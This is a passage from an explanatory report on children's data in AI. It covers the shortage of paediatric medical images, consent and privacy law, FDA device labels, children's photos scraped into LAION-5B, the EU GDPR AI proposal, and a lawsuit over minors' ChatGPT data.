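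| Type of scan | Adult images for each child's image |
|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 6 |
| X-ray | 128 |
| MRI | 298 |
| CT (X-ray images of slices through the body) | 317 |

In the 2025 version, all the children's ultrasound images came from one dataset of heart scans, so a developer working on children's kidneys or hips would have found no ultrasound images to use. X-ray, MRI and CT each had a single dataset that supplied at least 70% of the children's images.

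If the 6,026 children were spread evenly by age, there would be about 335 for each year of childhood, with all diseases and scan types combined. *Current State and Future of Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Interventional Radiology* (2026) similarly notes that even large samples pooled from several hospitals become small once research groups divide the children by age, weight and disease.

### Testing adult models on healthy children

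Hua and colleagues chose a task in which children are known to differ from adults. To look for an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, doctors divide the width of the heart by the width of the chest. In adults, a ratio above about 0.5 suggests enlargement. A baby's heart takes up more of the chest, so a ratio of 0.55 can be normal in a newborn. A model trained only on adult X-rays is likely to classify that heart as enlarged.

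The researchers trained a separate neural network on each of four large collections of mostly adult X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Each model estimated the probability that a heart was enlarged, and the researchers picked each model's cut-off to best balance catching enlarged hearts against wrongly flagging normal ones in adults. They then ran the models on X-rays of healthy children aged 0 to 10 from a Vietnamese children's hospital, so every heart a model flagged was a mistake.

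All four models made the most mistakes on children under two, and the error rate fell steadily with age. Lu, Hua and Erdman, in a Microsoft Research blog post about the 2025 version, put the rate as high as 50% for ages 0 to 1. A hospital relying on such a model could send half its healthy babies for further heart tests.

The Vietnamese hospital and its equipment are unlikely to explain the age pattern, since they would have affected older children as well. The pattern also remained after the team adjusted for the lower contrast that children's X-rays tend to have because hospitals use less radiation. On healthy adults, the models' errors showed no consistent trend with age.

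The researchers tested their own models, so the experiment does not measure how often products in hospitals make this mistake. It also included only healthy children, so it could not show how often the models miss a diseased heart. A hospital could set a higher cut-off for babies, but choosing it well would require X-rays of babies with and without enlarged hearts, labelled with their ages.

### How a scan enters a dataset

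The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), lets a hospital release records without the patient's authorisation once it has de-identified them. The hospital can do this by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, addresses, record numbers and exact dates (the "Safe Harbor" method), or by having a qualified expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. Muralidharan, Burgart and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for the use of pediatric data in artificial intelligence*, point out that US law on de-identified data does not distinguish children from adults.

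Research ethics rules seldom add a requirement to ask for consent. Someone who downloads nameless X-rays usually falls outside the HHS rules, like the scientists who download ABCD's coded data. The people who prepare the dataset do see names, but they may qualify for the HHS exemption for secondary use if they record the data in a form that does not readily identify patients and do not contact or try to re-identify them. Otherwise, an ethics board can waive permission and assent for a minimal-risk study, as Northwestern's board did for its teenage advisers. The board at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston waived consent for MIMIC-IV, a large public collection of hospital records.

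The GDPR is formally stricter. It bans the use of health data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and it also requires a legal basis, as it does for all personal data. The exceptions include explicit consent and scientific research, but the research exception applies only if EU or national law provides for it and the researchers put safeguards in place, such as replacing names with codes. The GDPR also generally treats research as compatible with the purpose for which a hospital first collected the data. Muralidharan and colleagues describe explicit consent as a prerequisite in Europe, which leaves out the research exception. Truly anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, but a coded scan is still personal data for a hospital that can match it to a patient.

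Researchers use children's data in this way in many countries. *PLUTO* describes software that finds the lungs in children's chest X-rays. Its developers used de-identified images from South Africa, China, Peru, Bangladesh, Brazil and Haiti, and did not need informed consent. Researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, used anonymised records to predict how long heart patients would stay, also without individual consent (*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*). They worked only on the hospital's secure system and did not share the data outside the hospital. A family might reasonably object less to that than to a dataset anyone can download, even though nobody asked them in either case.

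Once a dataset is public, other developers can build on it without a new ethics review. *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* describes training a model on more than 830,000 X-rays from four public collections, which required no further approval or consent. The patients' average age ranged from about 47 to 62 across the collections.

Waivers are well justified here because a hospital with 20 years of scans could not reach most of the families, and those it reached would be a biased sample. But a family that never hears about the dataset cannot object to its uses the way some ABCD families did. Neither can the child, even one who was 17 and could have fully understood a request.

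### Privacy rules do not require hospitals to delete children's ages

A third of the datasets give no ages, although Safe Harbor de-identification allows hospitals to keep children's ages. It restricts only ages over 89, which the hospital must delete or combine into a single group of 90 and over. The hospital must also remove exact dates of birth and of the scan, so whoever prepares the data should calculate the age before deleting the dates.

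Many de-identified datasets include ages. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* describes seven collections of chest X-rays and gives age ranges for six. The 2025 version of the review offers stronger evidence that ages are often missing for reasons other than privacy. Erdman and colleagues found eight combined datasets that left out patients' ages even though the original sources had published them. The people who combined the data had no privacy reason to hide what was already public, so they had probably not considered age important.

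Lu and colleagues also suggest that some dataset creators leave out ages for fear that patients could be identified. This fear is sometimes reasonable. If a small hospital publishes the scan of a four-year-old with a very rare tumour, a neighbour may know whose it is. HIPAA does not let a hospital rely on Safe Harbor if it knows that the remaining details could identify someone. Age bands reduce the risk. The *PLUTO* team divided children into those under 2, 2 to under 5, 5 to under 11 and 11 to under 18, which is enough to show whether software fails on babies.

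### Why children are missing when nobody has to ask

Some specialists do blame consent requirements for part of the shortage. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists stricter consent requirements, limited funding and privacy concerns as reasons for the shortage of children's images. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (2026) adds that consent requirements make it harder for hospitals to pool children's data. Consent is a plausible obstacle for new scans made for research, for images that identify the child, and for hospitals whose lawyers ask for permission when the law does not require it.

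Researchers sometimes leave children out even after a board has waived consent, so the need for parental permission does not explain every exclusion. In *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction*, researchers at two New York medical centres trained a model to detect weak hearts from chest CT scans taken between 2005 and 2023. Their boards waived consent, but the researchers still included only patients aged 18 or over. The age limit may have spared them the additional findings that a board must make for research on children. Another possible reason is that weak hearts mostly affect older people.

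The ABCD study's investigators, by contrast, asked a parent of every child and still enrolled nearly twice as many children as Hua and colleagues counted in all 135 datasets. Asking parents can therefore produce far more children's data than not asking, if a government pays for the work and the investigators set out to study children. ABCD would not have qualified for Hua and colleagues' review because scientists must apply for access to its data.

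Children also have fewer scans, which explains part of the shortage. They make up about 22% of the US population but had about 4% of the imaging examinations in seven US health systems in 2016. Older adults need more cancer screening, and doctors avoid exposing children to radiation. If the public datasets matched that 4%, they would include about 20,500 children instead of 6,026. Less scanning explains the drop from 22% to 4%, but not the further drop to 1.2% in the datasets. This comparison is rough because the 4% is a share of examinations, not patients, and many of the datasets come from outside the United States.

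Where children are treated probably explains part of the rest of the shortage. Many sick children, especially babies, go to children's hospitals, while many of the best-known public datasets come from hospitals that treat mainly adults. Erdman and colleagues found almost no infants even in the two mostly adult X-ray collections that included some children. The Vietnamese company VinBigData built a set of 18,000 mostly adult chest X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi. It then gathered 9,125 children's X-rays from the archive of a major children's hospital, as its *Pediatric chest X-ray* describes. The ratio between the two sets is about 2 to 1, compared with 128 to 1 across public X-ray datasets. VinBigData chose to collect children's scans and did not need a new law to do so.

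Rare diseases are a weaker explanation for the shortage. Few children have any particular cancer, so a developer needs many hospitals to find enough of them. But cancer datasets are not the main cause, because children's share barely rose when Erdman and colleagues left those datasets out. Chest infections and broken arms are common in children, and hospitals hold plenty of those X-rays.

The review excluded datasets that require the owner's approval, including most of the childhood cancer datasets in the Cancer Imaging Archive, a large US collection. The 1.2% figure therefore covers only data that anyone can download, and understates what an approved researcher can get. Owners restrict these datasets partly to protect children's privacy, much as PhysioNet withholds the raw audio of children's voices.

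Researchers' choices also contribute to the shortage. Until 2023, an annual competition to outline brain tumours on MRI scans used only adults' scans, although children get brain tumours too. Of the 46 conference papers that Erdman and colleagues read, only one was about children. Scarce data discourage work on children, which in turn reduces demand for the data. Hua and colleagues want hospitals to release more children's scans, researchers to report every patient's age, and organisers to set up competitions on children's medicine.

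### AI devices that may be used on children

Small markets explain the shortage of finished products better than the shortage of scans, since universities and public bodies release many datasets without selling anything. Health Imaging reports that high costs and low returns discouraged US drug companies from running trials in children until laws passed in 2002 and 2003 let the FDA reward companies for testing drugs on children and, in some cases, require it. Sammer and colleagues, who work at children's hospitals, want Congress to do something similar for medical imaging AI.

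The FDA also authorises AI software as a medical device. In *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024) examined the approval documents of 876 AI devices authorised up to March 2024. The FDA had authorised 149 of them, or 17%, for use in children. Another 292 were explicitly for adults, and the documents for the other 435 did not mention children.

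Of the 149 devices for children, 28 (19%) had documents reporting tests on data that included children. Companies had tested another 22 on adults only. For the remaining 99, the documents did not make clear whether any children were involved.

The 19% that Brewster and colleagues found is the share of devices with validation data from children. Companies use validation data to check the finished software, so a device trained entirely on adults would count towards the 19% if the company then tested it on 50 children. *The pediatric AI readiness framework* (Sezgin and Boch, 2026) makes the common mistake of giving the figure as the share of devices that used children's data in training. These documents don't show how many devices were trained on children's data.

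Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026) made a newer count, covering 952 devices up to November 2024, in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*. They found 42 devices (4.4%) with labels that gave specific ages under 18 and another 102 with general labels such as "all ages". The two groups make up 15% of the devices, close to Brewster and colleagues' 17%, so the 4.4% figure reflects a stricter definition more than a change in the share. Only five devices were for children alone, and the first of those reached the market in 2020.

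Companies may not have tested their devices on every age group that the general labels cover. None of the 102 "all ages" devices listed a registered clinical trial that would let a doctor check whether children took part, compared with six of the 42 devices labeled for specific ages. US regulations on device labels contain no instructions about age, and nearly 60% of the devices' labels did not mention it.

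For devices, the FDA treats patients as children until they turn 22, which adds to the confusion. Zapotoczny and colleagues found 116 devices whose labels included patients under 22, but 74 of those were only for people 18 and over. A doctor treating a baby may therefore be unable to tell from the label whether anyone tested the software on babies. Doctors can still use adult devices on children, as they do with many drugs.

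### Two sets of recommendations on consent and removal

ACCEPT-AI is a set of recommendations by Muralidharan and colleagues for anyone who uses children's data in AI research. They recommend recording who gave consent and how, including for children in state custody, whose legal guardian may be a public body. Researchers should also seek assent when a child is mature enough or regulations require it, adapt the request for children with developmental delays, and record the child's age at the time. They should disclose whether parents and children can later retrieve or remove the data. These proposals have no legal force and had not yet gone through a formal process for reaching expert consensus when they were published.

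In ACCEPT-AI, Muralidharan and colleagues also say that researchers should use children's data only to meet a clear need of children. They imagine a team that finds unlabelled children's images in a public database of skin photographs. This rule would stop a company from training a wrinkle detector for adults on children's skin, but it is hard to follow when a dataset gives no ages, because the developer cannot tell which photographs to remove.

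Sezgin and Boch's PAIR framework is a checklist for hospitals preparing to use an AI tool on children. Its seven areas include testing, costs and how the tool fits into doctors' work. They recommend that hospitals tell families when AI meaningfully influences care, seek a child's assent where feasible, and let doctors override the software. They state that the consent part does not cover secondary use of de-identified training data, which they leave to ethics boards, waivers and data agreements. They make no recommendation about removing a child's images.

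Neither framework gives a family much control over an ordinary hospital scan released without a name. PAIR does not apply to it, and ACCEPT-AI's disclosure about removal depends on speaking to the family, which a hospital working under a waiver has not done. If the hospital has also destroyed the list linking scans to patients, it cannot find the child's scan even if a parent asks.

### Photographs of children's faces

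Muralidharan and colleagues describe a harder case than an X-ray. A hospital enrols children in a study to train a model that assesses vascular malformations of the face, which are abnormal blood vessels that can leave a visible mark. The researchers need photographs of the children's faces, and anyone who knows a child could recognise her in the picture.

Removing names would not be enough, because Safe Harbor also requires a hospital to remove full-face photographs. Blurring the face would hide the mark the model needs. Cropping might work for a small mark on the chin, but a classmate could recognise a large mark by its shape, even in a tight crop. The researchers therefore need a parent's permission unless a board waives it. A waiver would be difficult to justify, because they are enrolling the children in person and can easily ask a parent.

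Suppose one of the patients is a four-year-old girl. Under ACCEPT-AI, the researchers would tell her mother why they need recognisable photographs, what the risks, benefits and alternatives are, and whether the family could remove the photographs later. The girl is younger than the age at which ethics boards usually expect formal assent, so the decision is her mother's. The mother has a better reason to agree than the parents in Google's project, because a good model might help her daughter and other children with the same condition. She may also find it hard to refuse the hospital that treats her daughter.

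At 12, the girl sees one of the photographs and wants it deleted. ACCEPT-AI does not give her a right to have it removed. It recommends that researchers disclose at enrolment how likely it is that a photograph cannot be removed after training. A team that told her mother then that removal would be impossible has followed the recommendation, even though the girl was four and could not have understood the warning.

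The researchers could offer more than that. They could follow the terms of the Alexa order by deleting the photograph and leaving it out of future models, while keeping the existing model. They could also ask other teams to delete their copies. A form that explained this would tell her mother much more than a general statement that removal may not be possible.

ACCEPT-AI's checklist does not include asking the girl again when she turns 18. US research rules may require it because her face still identifies her, as they do for ABCD participants. A child whose X-ray is in a public dataset without their name is not asked at 18.

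PAIR gives little guidance on these photographs. Its consent recommendations apply to clinics that use the finished model, and it leaves de-identified training data to other rules. Recognisable photographs collected for training fall into neither category. When a clinic later uses the model on another child, PAIR recommends that staff tell that child's parents that software helped with the assessment, but it does not recommend telling them whose faces the model was trained on.

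## Children's photographs scraped from the web

LAION-5B is a public list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, built the list by scraping, which means using software to copy material from web pages automatically. LAION did not know who was in the pictures. In 2024 Human Rights Watch, an international campaign group, found that some of the links led to photos of identifiable children. Neither the children nor their families knew that the list linked to these photos.

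LAION-5B contains links to images rather than the images themselves, so developers have to download each image before training on it. Developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, were among those who used the list (Fortune, 2024). During training, a neural network learns to estimate the random noise that a program has added to a picture, using the caption as a clue. Once trained, it can start from pure noise and produce a new picture that fits a user's caption. If a family takes a photo offline, developers can no longer download it, but those who already did keep their copies.

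### What Human Rights Watch found

In June 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding at least 170 photos of Brazilian children from at least 10 states. One shows a 2-year-old girl touching her newborn sister's fingers. The caption and the information embedded in the file give both girls' names and the exact location of the hospital where the baby was born.

A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 photos of children, from every Australian state and territory. One shows two boys, aged 3 and 4, holding paintbrushes in front of a mural. Its caption gives their full names and ages and the name of their preschool in Perth. The investigators could find nothing else about the boys online. Other photos showed births, school swimming carnivals and First Nations toddlers dancing to a song in their own language.

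Many of these photos had previously reached only a few people, and the investigators could not find them through an online search. Families had posted some on personal blogs, and schools or photographers hired by families had uploaded others. One came from a YouTube video that its creator had marked "unlisted", which keeps a video out of YouTube's search results.

### Why the counts are minimums

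Human Rights Watch found 360 photos of children from Brazil and Australia after reviewing less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B, or at most 5,850 images. That rate of about 6% is unlikely to hold for the whole dataset. If it did, about 360 million images would show children from these two countries, which together have about 3% of the world's people. Australia would also have more of these photos than Brazil, although Brazil's population is about eight times as large.

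These figures make sense only if the investigators looked where they expected to find such children. A search like that is a good way to prove that the photos are on the list, but it can't show how common they are. The true number must be higher than 360, because almost all of the list remains unexamined. The investigators would also presumably have missed a Brazilian girl if neither the caption nor the picture indicated her country.

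Estimating how many photos of identifiable children the list contains requires a random sample. If an auditor drew 5,850 links at random and found six such photos, the best estimate for the full list of 5.85 billion links would be six million, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 13 million.

Rachel Hong and colleagues published an audit of this kind in 2025. They examined 0.1% of CommonPool, a newer public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, and found thousands of identity documents, including passports and birth certificates. CommonPool's makers had used software to blur faces, but the auditors estimated that it missed about 102 million. Those faces belong to people of all ages, and nobody knows how many are children's.

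### LAION's response

LAION confirmed that its list included the photos Human Rights Watch had found, and promised to remove them. It also argued that children and their guardians were responsible for taking the photos off the internet, which it called the most effective protection. Removing a photo from one list does not stop later scrapers from collecting it, but a family can take a photo down only if it knows where the photo is and controls the page, which a parent does not when the photo is on a preschool's website.

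By September 2024, LAION had released a new version of the dataset without the reported photos, and Human Rights Watch checked that they were gone. According to Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024), the removed photos showed 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children. The clean-up also followed a December 2023 report by the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, which identified known images of child sexual abuse in the dataset.

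Models trained on the old list keep what they learned from it, as Amazon's models did under the Alexa settlement. Human Rights Watch could investigate LAION only because the list was public, and it stresses that nobody outside the companies examines their private datasets. A company with the same photos in a private dataset would therefore have escaped the criticism LAION drew, which gives developers a reason to keep their data secret.

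### How the photos could harm a child

One of the two harms Human Rights Watch describes is that a model may reproduce a training photo, exposing a picture that few people had seen. LAION disputed that models trained on its dataset could reproduce personal data verbatim. Image generators are most likely to copy pictures that appear many times in the training data, so the risk for a family photo that appears once is probably small, though not zero.

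The other harm is deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. At least 85 girls in Brazil and about 50 in Melbourne have reported sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves. The people who made them used photos from the girls' social media profiles, so removing a girl's photo from LAION-5B would not have protected her. Human Rights Watch argues that training on real children helps a model make convincing images of any child. If that is right, the photo of the Perth boys contributes very slightly to the harm done to children their family doesn't know, and a parent deciding only for her own son has no reason to take that into account.

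Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026) states that Australia's online safety regulator received more than 100 reports between January and March 2026 about anonymous accounts that misused images from schools' websites and social media pages. Much of the material was AI-generated. In July the regulator urged schools to review how they share photos.

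Australia published a draft Children's Online Privacy Code in March 2026 and expects to finish it this year. Human Rights Watch wants the code to explicitly ban scraping children's photos for AI training. It has also taken the Brazilian findings to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, citing articles of the Convention that include Article 12, the child's right to be heard.

### Why nobody could have given permission

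A parent who posts a birthday photo accepts the platform's terms of use, which govern what the platform may do. Accepting those terms does not mean agreeing that a stranger may train an image generator on the photo. YouTube's terms prohibit collecting information that might identify a person, including images of faces, except in certain circumstances, and Human Rights Watch thinks the copying of the unlisted video violated them. Some families posted their photos a decade before LAION-5B existed and could not have foreseen this use.

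Nobody asked the children in these photographs for their assent, and some were newborns. Often someone other than a parent had posted the photo. A parent may have let a preschool publish pictures of its mural day, but that permission extends at most to the preschool.

Mozilla's staff doubted that they could handle a few hundred consent forms from families who were offering their children's voices. LAION did not know who the children or their parents were. To ask for permission, it would have had to work out which of 5.85 billion pictures showed children, identify them and trace their parents. Even trying would have meant collecting much more personal data about the children than the list contained.

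The US research rules, COPPA and Article 8 of the GDPR mostly do not apply to photos that a parent or school has posted publicly. Brazilian law may be stricter. Hye Jung Han, who wrote the Human Rights Watch report, told Fortune that the law prohibits processing children's data without a guardian's consent. But she wrote in the report that it does not protect children sufficiently, and 170 photos were on the list despite the law.

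### Legitimate interests, step by step

Companies that train AI on scraped data in Europe usually rely on the GDPR's "legitimate interests" ground (Article 6(1)(f)). Because LAION is based in Germany, the GDPR applies to it and protects Australian children in its data as well as German ones. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data protection authorities, warns in its draft *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024) against treating this ground either as a last resort or as an automatic choice. To use it, an organisation has to pass three tests, which the photo of the two boys in Perth illustrates.

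The organisation must have a legitimate purpose, a requirement that is easy to meet. In October 2024 the EU's highest court confirmed, in a case about the Dutch lawn tennis association, that a commercial interest can be legitimate (Inside Privacy, 2024). Building an image generator would very probably qualify.

The processing must also be necessary, so the organisation cannot rely on this ground if it could reasonably reach the same goal with less intrusion. Even if a developer needs millions of varied pictures, it probably does not need the full names of two boys and their preschool. It could strip names from captions and filter out faces. If it specifically wanted children's faces, it could pay families for them, as Google did. The developer's best answer is that no filter works perfectly on billions of images, and the imperfect results of CommonPool's blurring software support that.

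Finally, the organisation has to weigh its interest against those of the people in the data. Article 6(1)(f) gives extra weight to a child's interests, but they do not automatically prevail, so the article does not ban the use of children's data. In the Perth case, the family could not have expected this use, the caption makes the boys easy to find, and the possible harm includes sexual deepfakes. In its favour, the developer can cite the small role of any single photo and any safeguards it has added. A developer that kept the caption would probably fail this test, but one that removed the names and blurred the faces would have a reasonable case.

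Regulators have not settled how much extra weight to give a child's interests. In December 2024 the EDPB answered questions from the Irish data protection authority about training AI models on personal data. Armangau (2024), in *EU data watchdog sets terms for AI model's legitimate use*, describes a three-stage test and notes that the board left national authorities some leeway. Authorities in two countries could therefore reach different conclusions about the same preschool photo.

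When an organisation relies on legitimate interests, people can object, and the organisation must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. This right is of little use to the boys' family, because LAION told them nothing and they could not have found the photo by searching.

### The EU proposal to name AI in the GDPR

The EU may soon write this legal ground for AI into the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Article 88c, which would recognise developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, companies would still have to show necessity, pass the balancing test, limit the data they use, be open about it, and give people an unconditional right to object.

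The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first explicitly rejected the idea in their April 2026 draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July and put the clause back as Article 88bis. The privacy group noyb obtained the Irish draft on 21 September, according to The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026).

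Two days later the European Trade Union Committee for Education, which represents teachers' unions, called on governments to reject it. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) argues that educational technology companies would be able to train AI on data that pupils hand over to learn, such as marks, special educational needs and behaviour records. The unions also fear that once the law names AI development as a legitimate interest, regulators will presume AI development is valuable to society and tend to favour a company's interests over a pupil's.

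ETUCE also complains that the Council had removed "an exclusion for children" that was in the Commission's version. The loss is limited because, as the unions acknowledge, the wording on children in Article 6(1)(f) would stay. They think that wording is too general to protect pupils, since countries interpret it differently. It gives children's interests more weight but does not exclude their data. The unions have a stronger complaint about the right to object, which the September draft had dropped.

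The Council agreed its position on 21 October. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German summary of the text, explains that companies could process personal data to develop and run AI under Article 6(1)(f) without asking for consent. The article's balancing test would still apply, and people could object under the GDPR's existing rules. Those rules let a company refuse an objection if its reasons are compelling enough, so this right to object is weaker than the unconditional one the Commission had proposed.

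The Council's text has a narrower rule for sensitive data such as health information. Companies may not collect such data deliberately, but some may remain in training data by accident. A company that finds any must delete them or, where that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

The proposers want to make the law clearer and cheaper to follow. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the Commission's case that companies need legal certainty and Europe needs to be more competitive. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, as saying the whole package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". Companies already train on this basis, and KIberblick notes that its legality has been disputed,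 so the uncertainty is real.

Data protection authorities doubt that the clause is needed. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor pointed out that companies can already rely on legitimate interests for AI in some cases (EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*). noyb's *AI* (2026) claims that the approved text would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, even if the data comes from people who have never been customers of an AI company.

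The dispute is about which of the three tests the clause affects. The clause changes little if it only confirms that building AI is a legitimate purpose, because the purpose test was already easy to pass. If regulators and courts also read it as a sign that AI should usually prevail in the final balancing test, it changes a great deal, and children would lose most because that test is where the law protects them. KIberblick's account of the text supports the narrow reading, so noyb's "automatically" looks too strong. But lawmakers rarely add a clause that changes nothing, and a company's lawyers would certainly argue for the broader reading.

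The proposal is not yet law. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), though noyb counts Germany as a supporter of the AI clause. Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until Parliament settles its position, which it expects to do in February 2027.

Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree about data protection. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) quotes Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, as refusing any compromise on it. Aura Salla, from the centre-right, believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. They were working through more than 1,500 amendments in the autumn, so the text could still change, including the wording on children.

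### Letting a group decide

One alternative to asking each family is to let a group decide. The case for this is strong with scraped photos because no one can reach the families individually. Also, if Human Rights Watch is right that models trained on children's photos are used to make deepfakes, the worst harm falls on other people's children. A parent who agrees to the use of her daughter's picture is then also, to a very small degree, agreeing on behalf of her daughter's classmates.

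During periods of mourning, many First Nations peoples in Australia restrict the reproduction of photos of people who have died, and Human Rights Watch notes that a model that permanently retains a photo may harm them in particular. A community body could tell dataset makers which pictures to leave out, and it would be far easier to find than thousands of parents. The ABCD study takes a modest step in this direction by requiring a second agreement before researchers publish separate findings about Native American participants.

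It is less clear who could speak for "children in Brazil" or "pupils at European schools". A teachers' union can object, as ETUCE did, but pupils did not elect it. A group with the power to consent for children could also overrule a family that wants to refuse. This is less of a problem if the group can only refuse, or if families can still opt out of whatever it accepts. An Australian ban on scraping children's photos would be a collective refusal by government, and parents would not have to search for pictures they can't find.

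A ban on scraping children's photographs would be hard to obey because developers would first have to identify which photographs show children, and age-estimation software makes its largest errors on teenagers. A cautious developer would drop every face that might belong to someone under about 25, which would also exclude many young adults.

### In the data, but with no age attached

Nobody applied consent rules to LAION-5B, so the rules did not keep children out of it. Its 5.85 billion links very probably lead to far more pictures of children than all the medical datasets in Hua and colleagues' review contain, but those pictures would be of little help to a developer who wanted to know how well a model works for children.

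LAION's list gives a link and a caption for each image but doesn't record age. We know that the Perth boys were 3 and 4 only because the caption gave their ages, and that caption also makes them easy to trace. A third of public medical datasets lack ages too, but a hospital could look them up in its records, while LAION has no such records. The developer could estimate ages with software, but that would mean analysing the faces of millions of children who never agreed to be in the data, and the software's errors would carry over into any result.

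Researchers can measure how often a speech recogniser fails on 3-year-olds because someone recorded 3-year-olds, noted their ages and checked the transcripts. A comparable test of software that describes photos would need photos of children of known ages, with correct descriptions. A parent would have to supply the photos or allow their use, so a developer who trained the software without permission would still need permission to test it this way.

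The photos are also an unrepresentative sample of childhood. They come from families and schools that post pictures, mostly of birthdays, costumes and carnivals. Children whose parents keep photos private are missing, and the children who are included rarely appear in ordinary or unhappy moments. Researchers can't correct for this with weights, as the ABCD analysts do for family income, without knowing who the children are.

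More and better data would clearly help a child who wants a reading tutor to understand her, but it is much less clear that children gain when an image generator gets better at drawing them. Software that describes pictures to a blind child should recognise other children correctly, and a generator that draws every child as a small adult would be a poor tool for illustrating a children's book. But a generator that draws children well can also make a more convincing fake photo of a real girl, and children whose photos are used as training data have no say in which of these uses they serve.

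## Teenagers' chatbot conversations

On 13 October 2026 a mother in Hawaii sued OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, over data from her 12-year-old daughter and 16-year-old son. Unlike the families whose photos ended up in LAION-5B, who never dealt with its makers, these children had accounts with OpenAI and clicked a button to accept its terms. Their lawyers argue that the click had no legal effect under California law. They filed *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* in federal court in San Francisco and want to represent everyone in the United States who accepted the terms while under 18. Their account of OpenAI's conduct is an allegation, and no court had ruled on it by the next day, when Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) described the complaint.

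### One click in place of a parent

The lawyers suing OpenAI allege that a child only has to give a name, claim to be at least 13 and click "Continue" to open an account. OpenAI's terms exclude children under 13 and require a parent's or guardian's permission for anyone under 18, but the lawyers allege that the company never contacts the parent. Paul Yetter, who leads the case, said OpenAI treats the click "as proof that their parent consented" (Maxwell, 2026, *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data*).

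Mozilla's staff did not want to rely on an unchecked condition of this kind for Common Voice, because of the legal risk. The Hawaii case may show how large that risk is.

The daughter began using ChatGPT in February 2026, at first for questions about dinner and homework. Later she sent selfies because she was worried about acne, and asked what a normal weight was for her age. Maxwell reports that her brother asked it for help with homework and relationships and shared pictures of himself and his surroundings. The lawyers argue that the chatbot's memory, follow-up questions and imitation of users' style encouraged children to reveal more and more. They also allege that OpenAI builds a profile of each child and trains its models on what children write.

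Staff on the ABCD brain study also ask children about their moods, friends and families, but they do so after a parent has read an eleven-page form. The child knows that the questions are part of a study and can skip any of them. A girl who asks a chatbot about her weight, however, has no particular reason to think she is contributing data.

*OpenAI sued over children safety and data use* (Arntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the lawsuit "misguided" and pointed to its protections for younger users.

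### The argument from contract law

COPPA covers only children under 13, so the requirement that the 16-year-old have a parent's permission comes from OpenAI's own terms. In March 2026 the Senate passed COPPA 2.0, a bill that would extend privacy protection to teenagers, according to *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Senate Passage* (2026), from Senator Markey's office. The bill also needs the House's approval.

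COPPA could protect the 12-year-old if OpenAI had actual knowledge of her age. The lawyers describe a child under 13 who told ChatGPT her age and kept using it. A court would have to decide whether telling a chatbot counts as telling the company that runs it. Even if COPPA applies, only governments can enforce it and parents have no right to sue, which is probably one reason the lawyers turned to contract law.

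Ordinarily a minor's contract stands until the minor cancels it, but a void contract never takes effect. The lawyers say OpenAI's terms are void because of section 6701 of California's Family Code, under which a minor cannot "give a delegation of power" or make a contract about personal property that is not in the minor's "immediate possession or control". They also cite section 1568.5 of the Civil Code, under which a minor's statement that a parent has consented does not count as consent. If both arguments succeed, OpenAI has no valid agreement from either the child or the parent.

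The lawyers argue that if OpenAI's terms are void, so is their arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. They also argue that section 6701 applies whatever the company knew about a user's age. The class would then include a 14-year-old who typed in an adult's age, as well as those who gave their real age.

Much depends on whether a conversation is the kind of property section 6701 covers. OpenAI could argue that a girl has a message in her possession when she types it. Her lawyers could reply that the terms also cover messages she has not yet written and the profile OpenAI makes of her, which she never possesses. They call the application of these laws "straightforward", but acknowledge that nobody has asked a California court to apply them to an AI company before.

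If the argument succeeds, online services outside AI could also lose the ability to enforce the terms that their users under 18 accepted, and a judge uneasy about that would have a reason to read the section narrowly. The argument also makes no allowance for maturity. A 17-year-old who could consent to an HIV-prevention trial in some states would be unable to let a company use a homework question they had asked its chatbot.

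### A share of the company

The lawyers want restitution, punitive damages and a share of OpenAI's equity, or the cash value of that share. They compare the company to a thief who turns stolen grapes into wine and owes the victim the value of the wine. Each child's share would depend on how many tokens the child had contributed. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that language models process.

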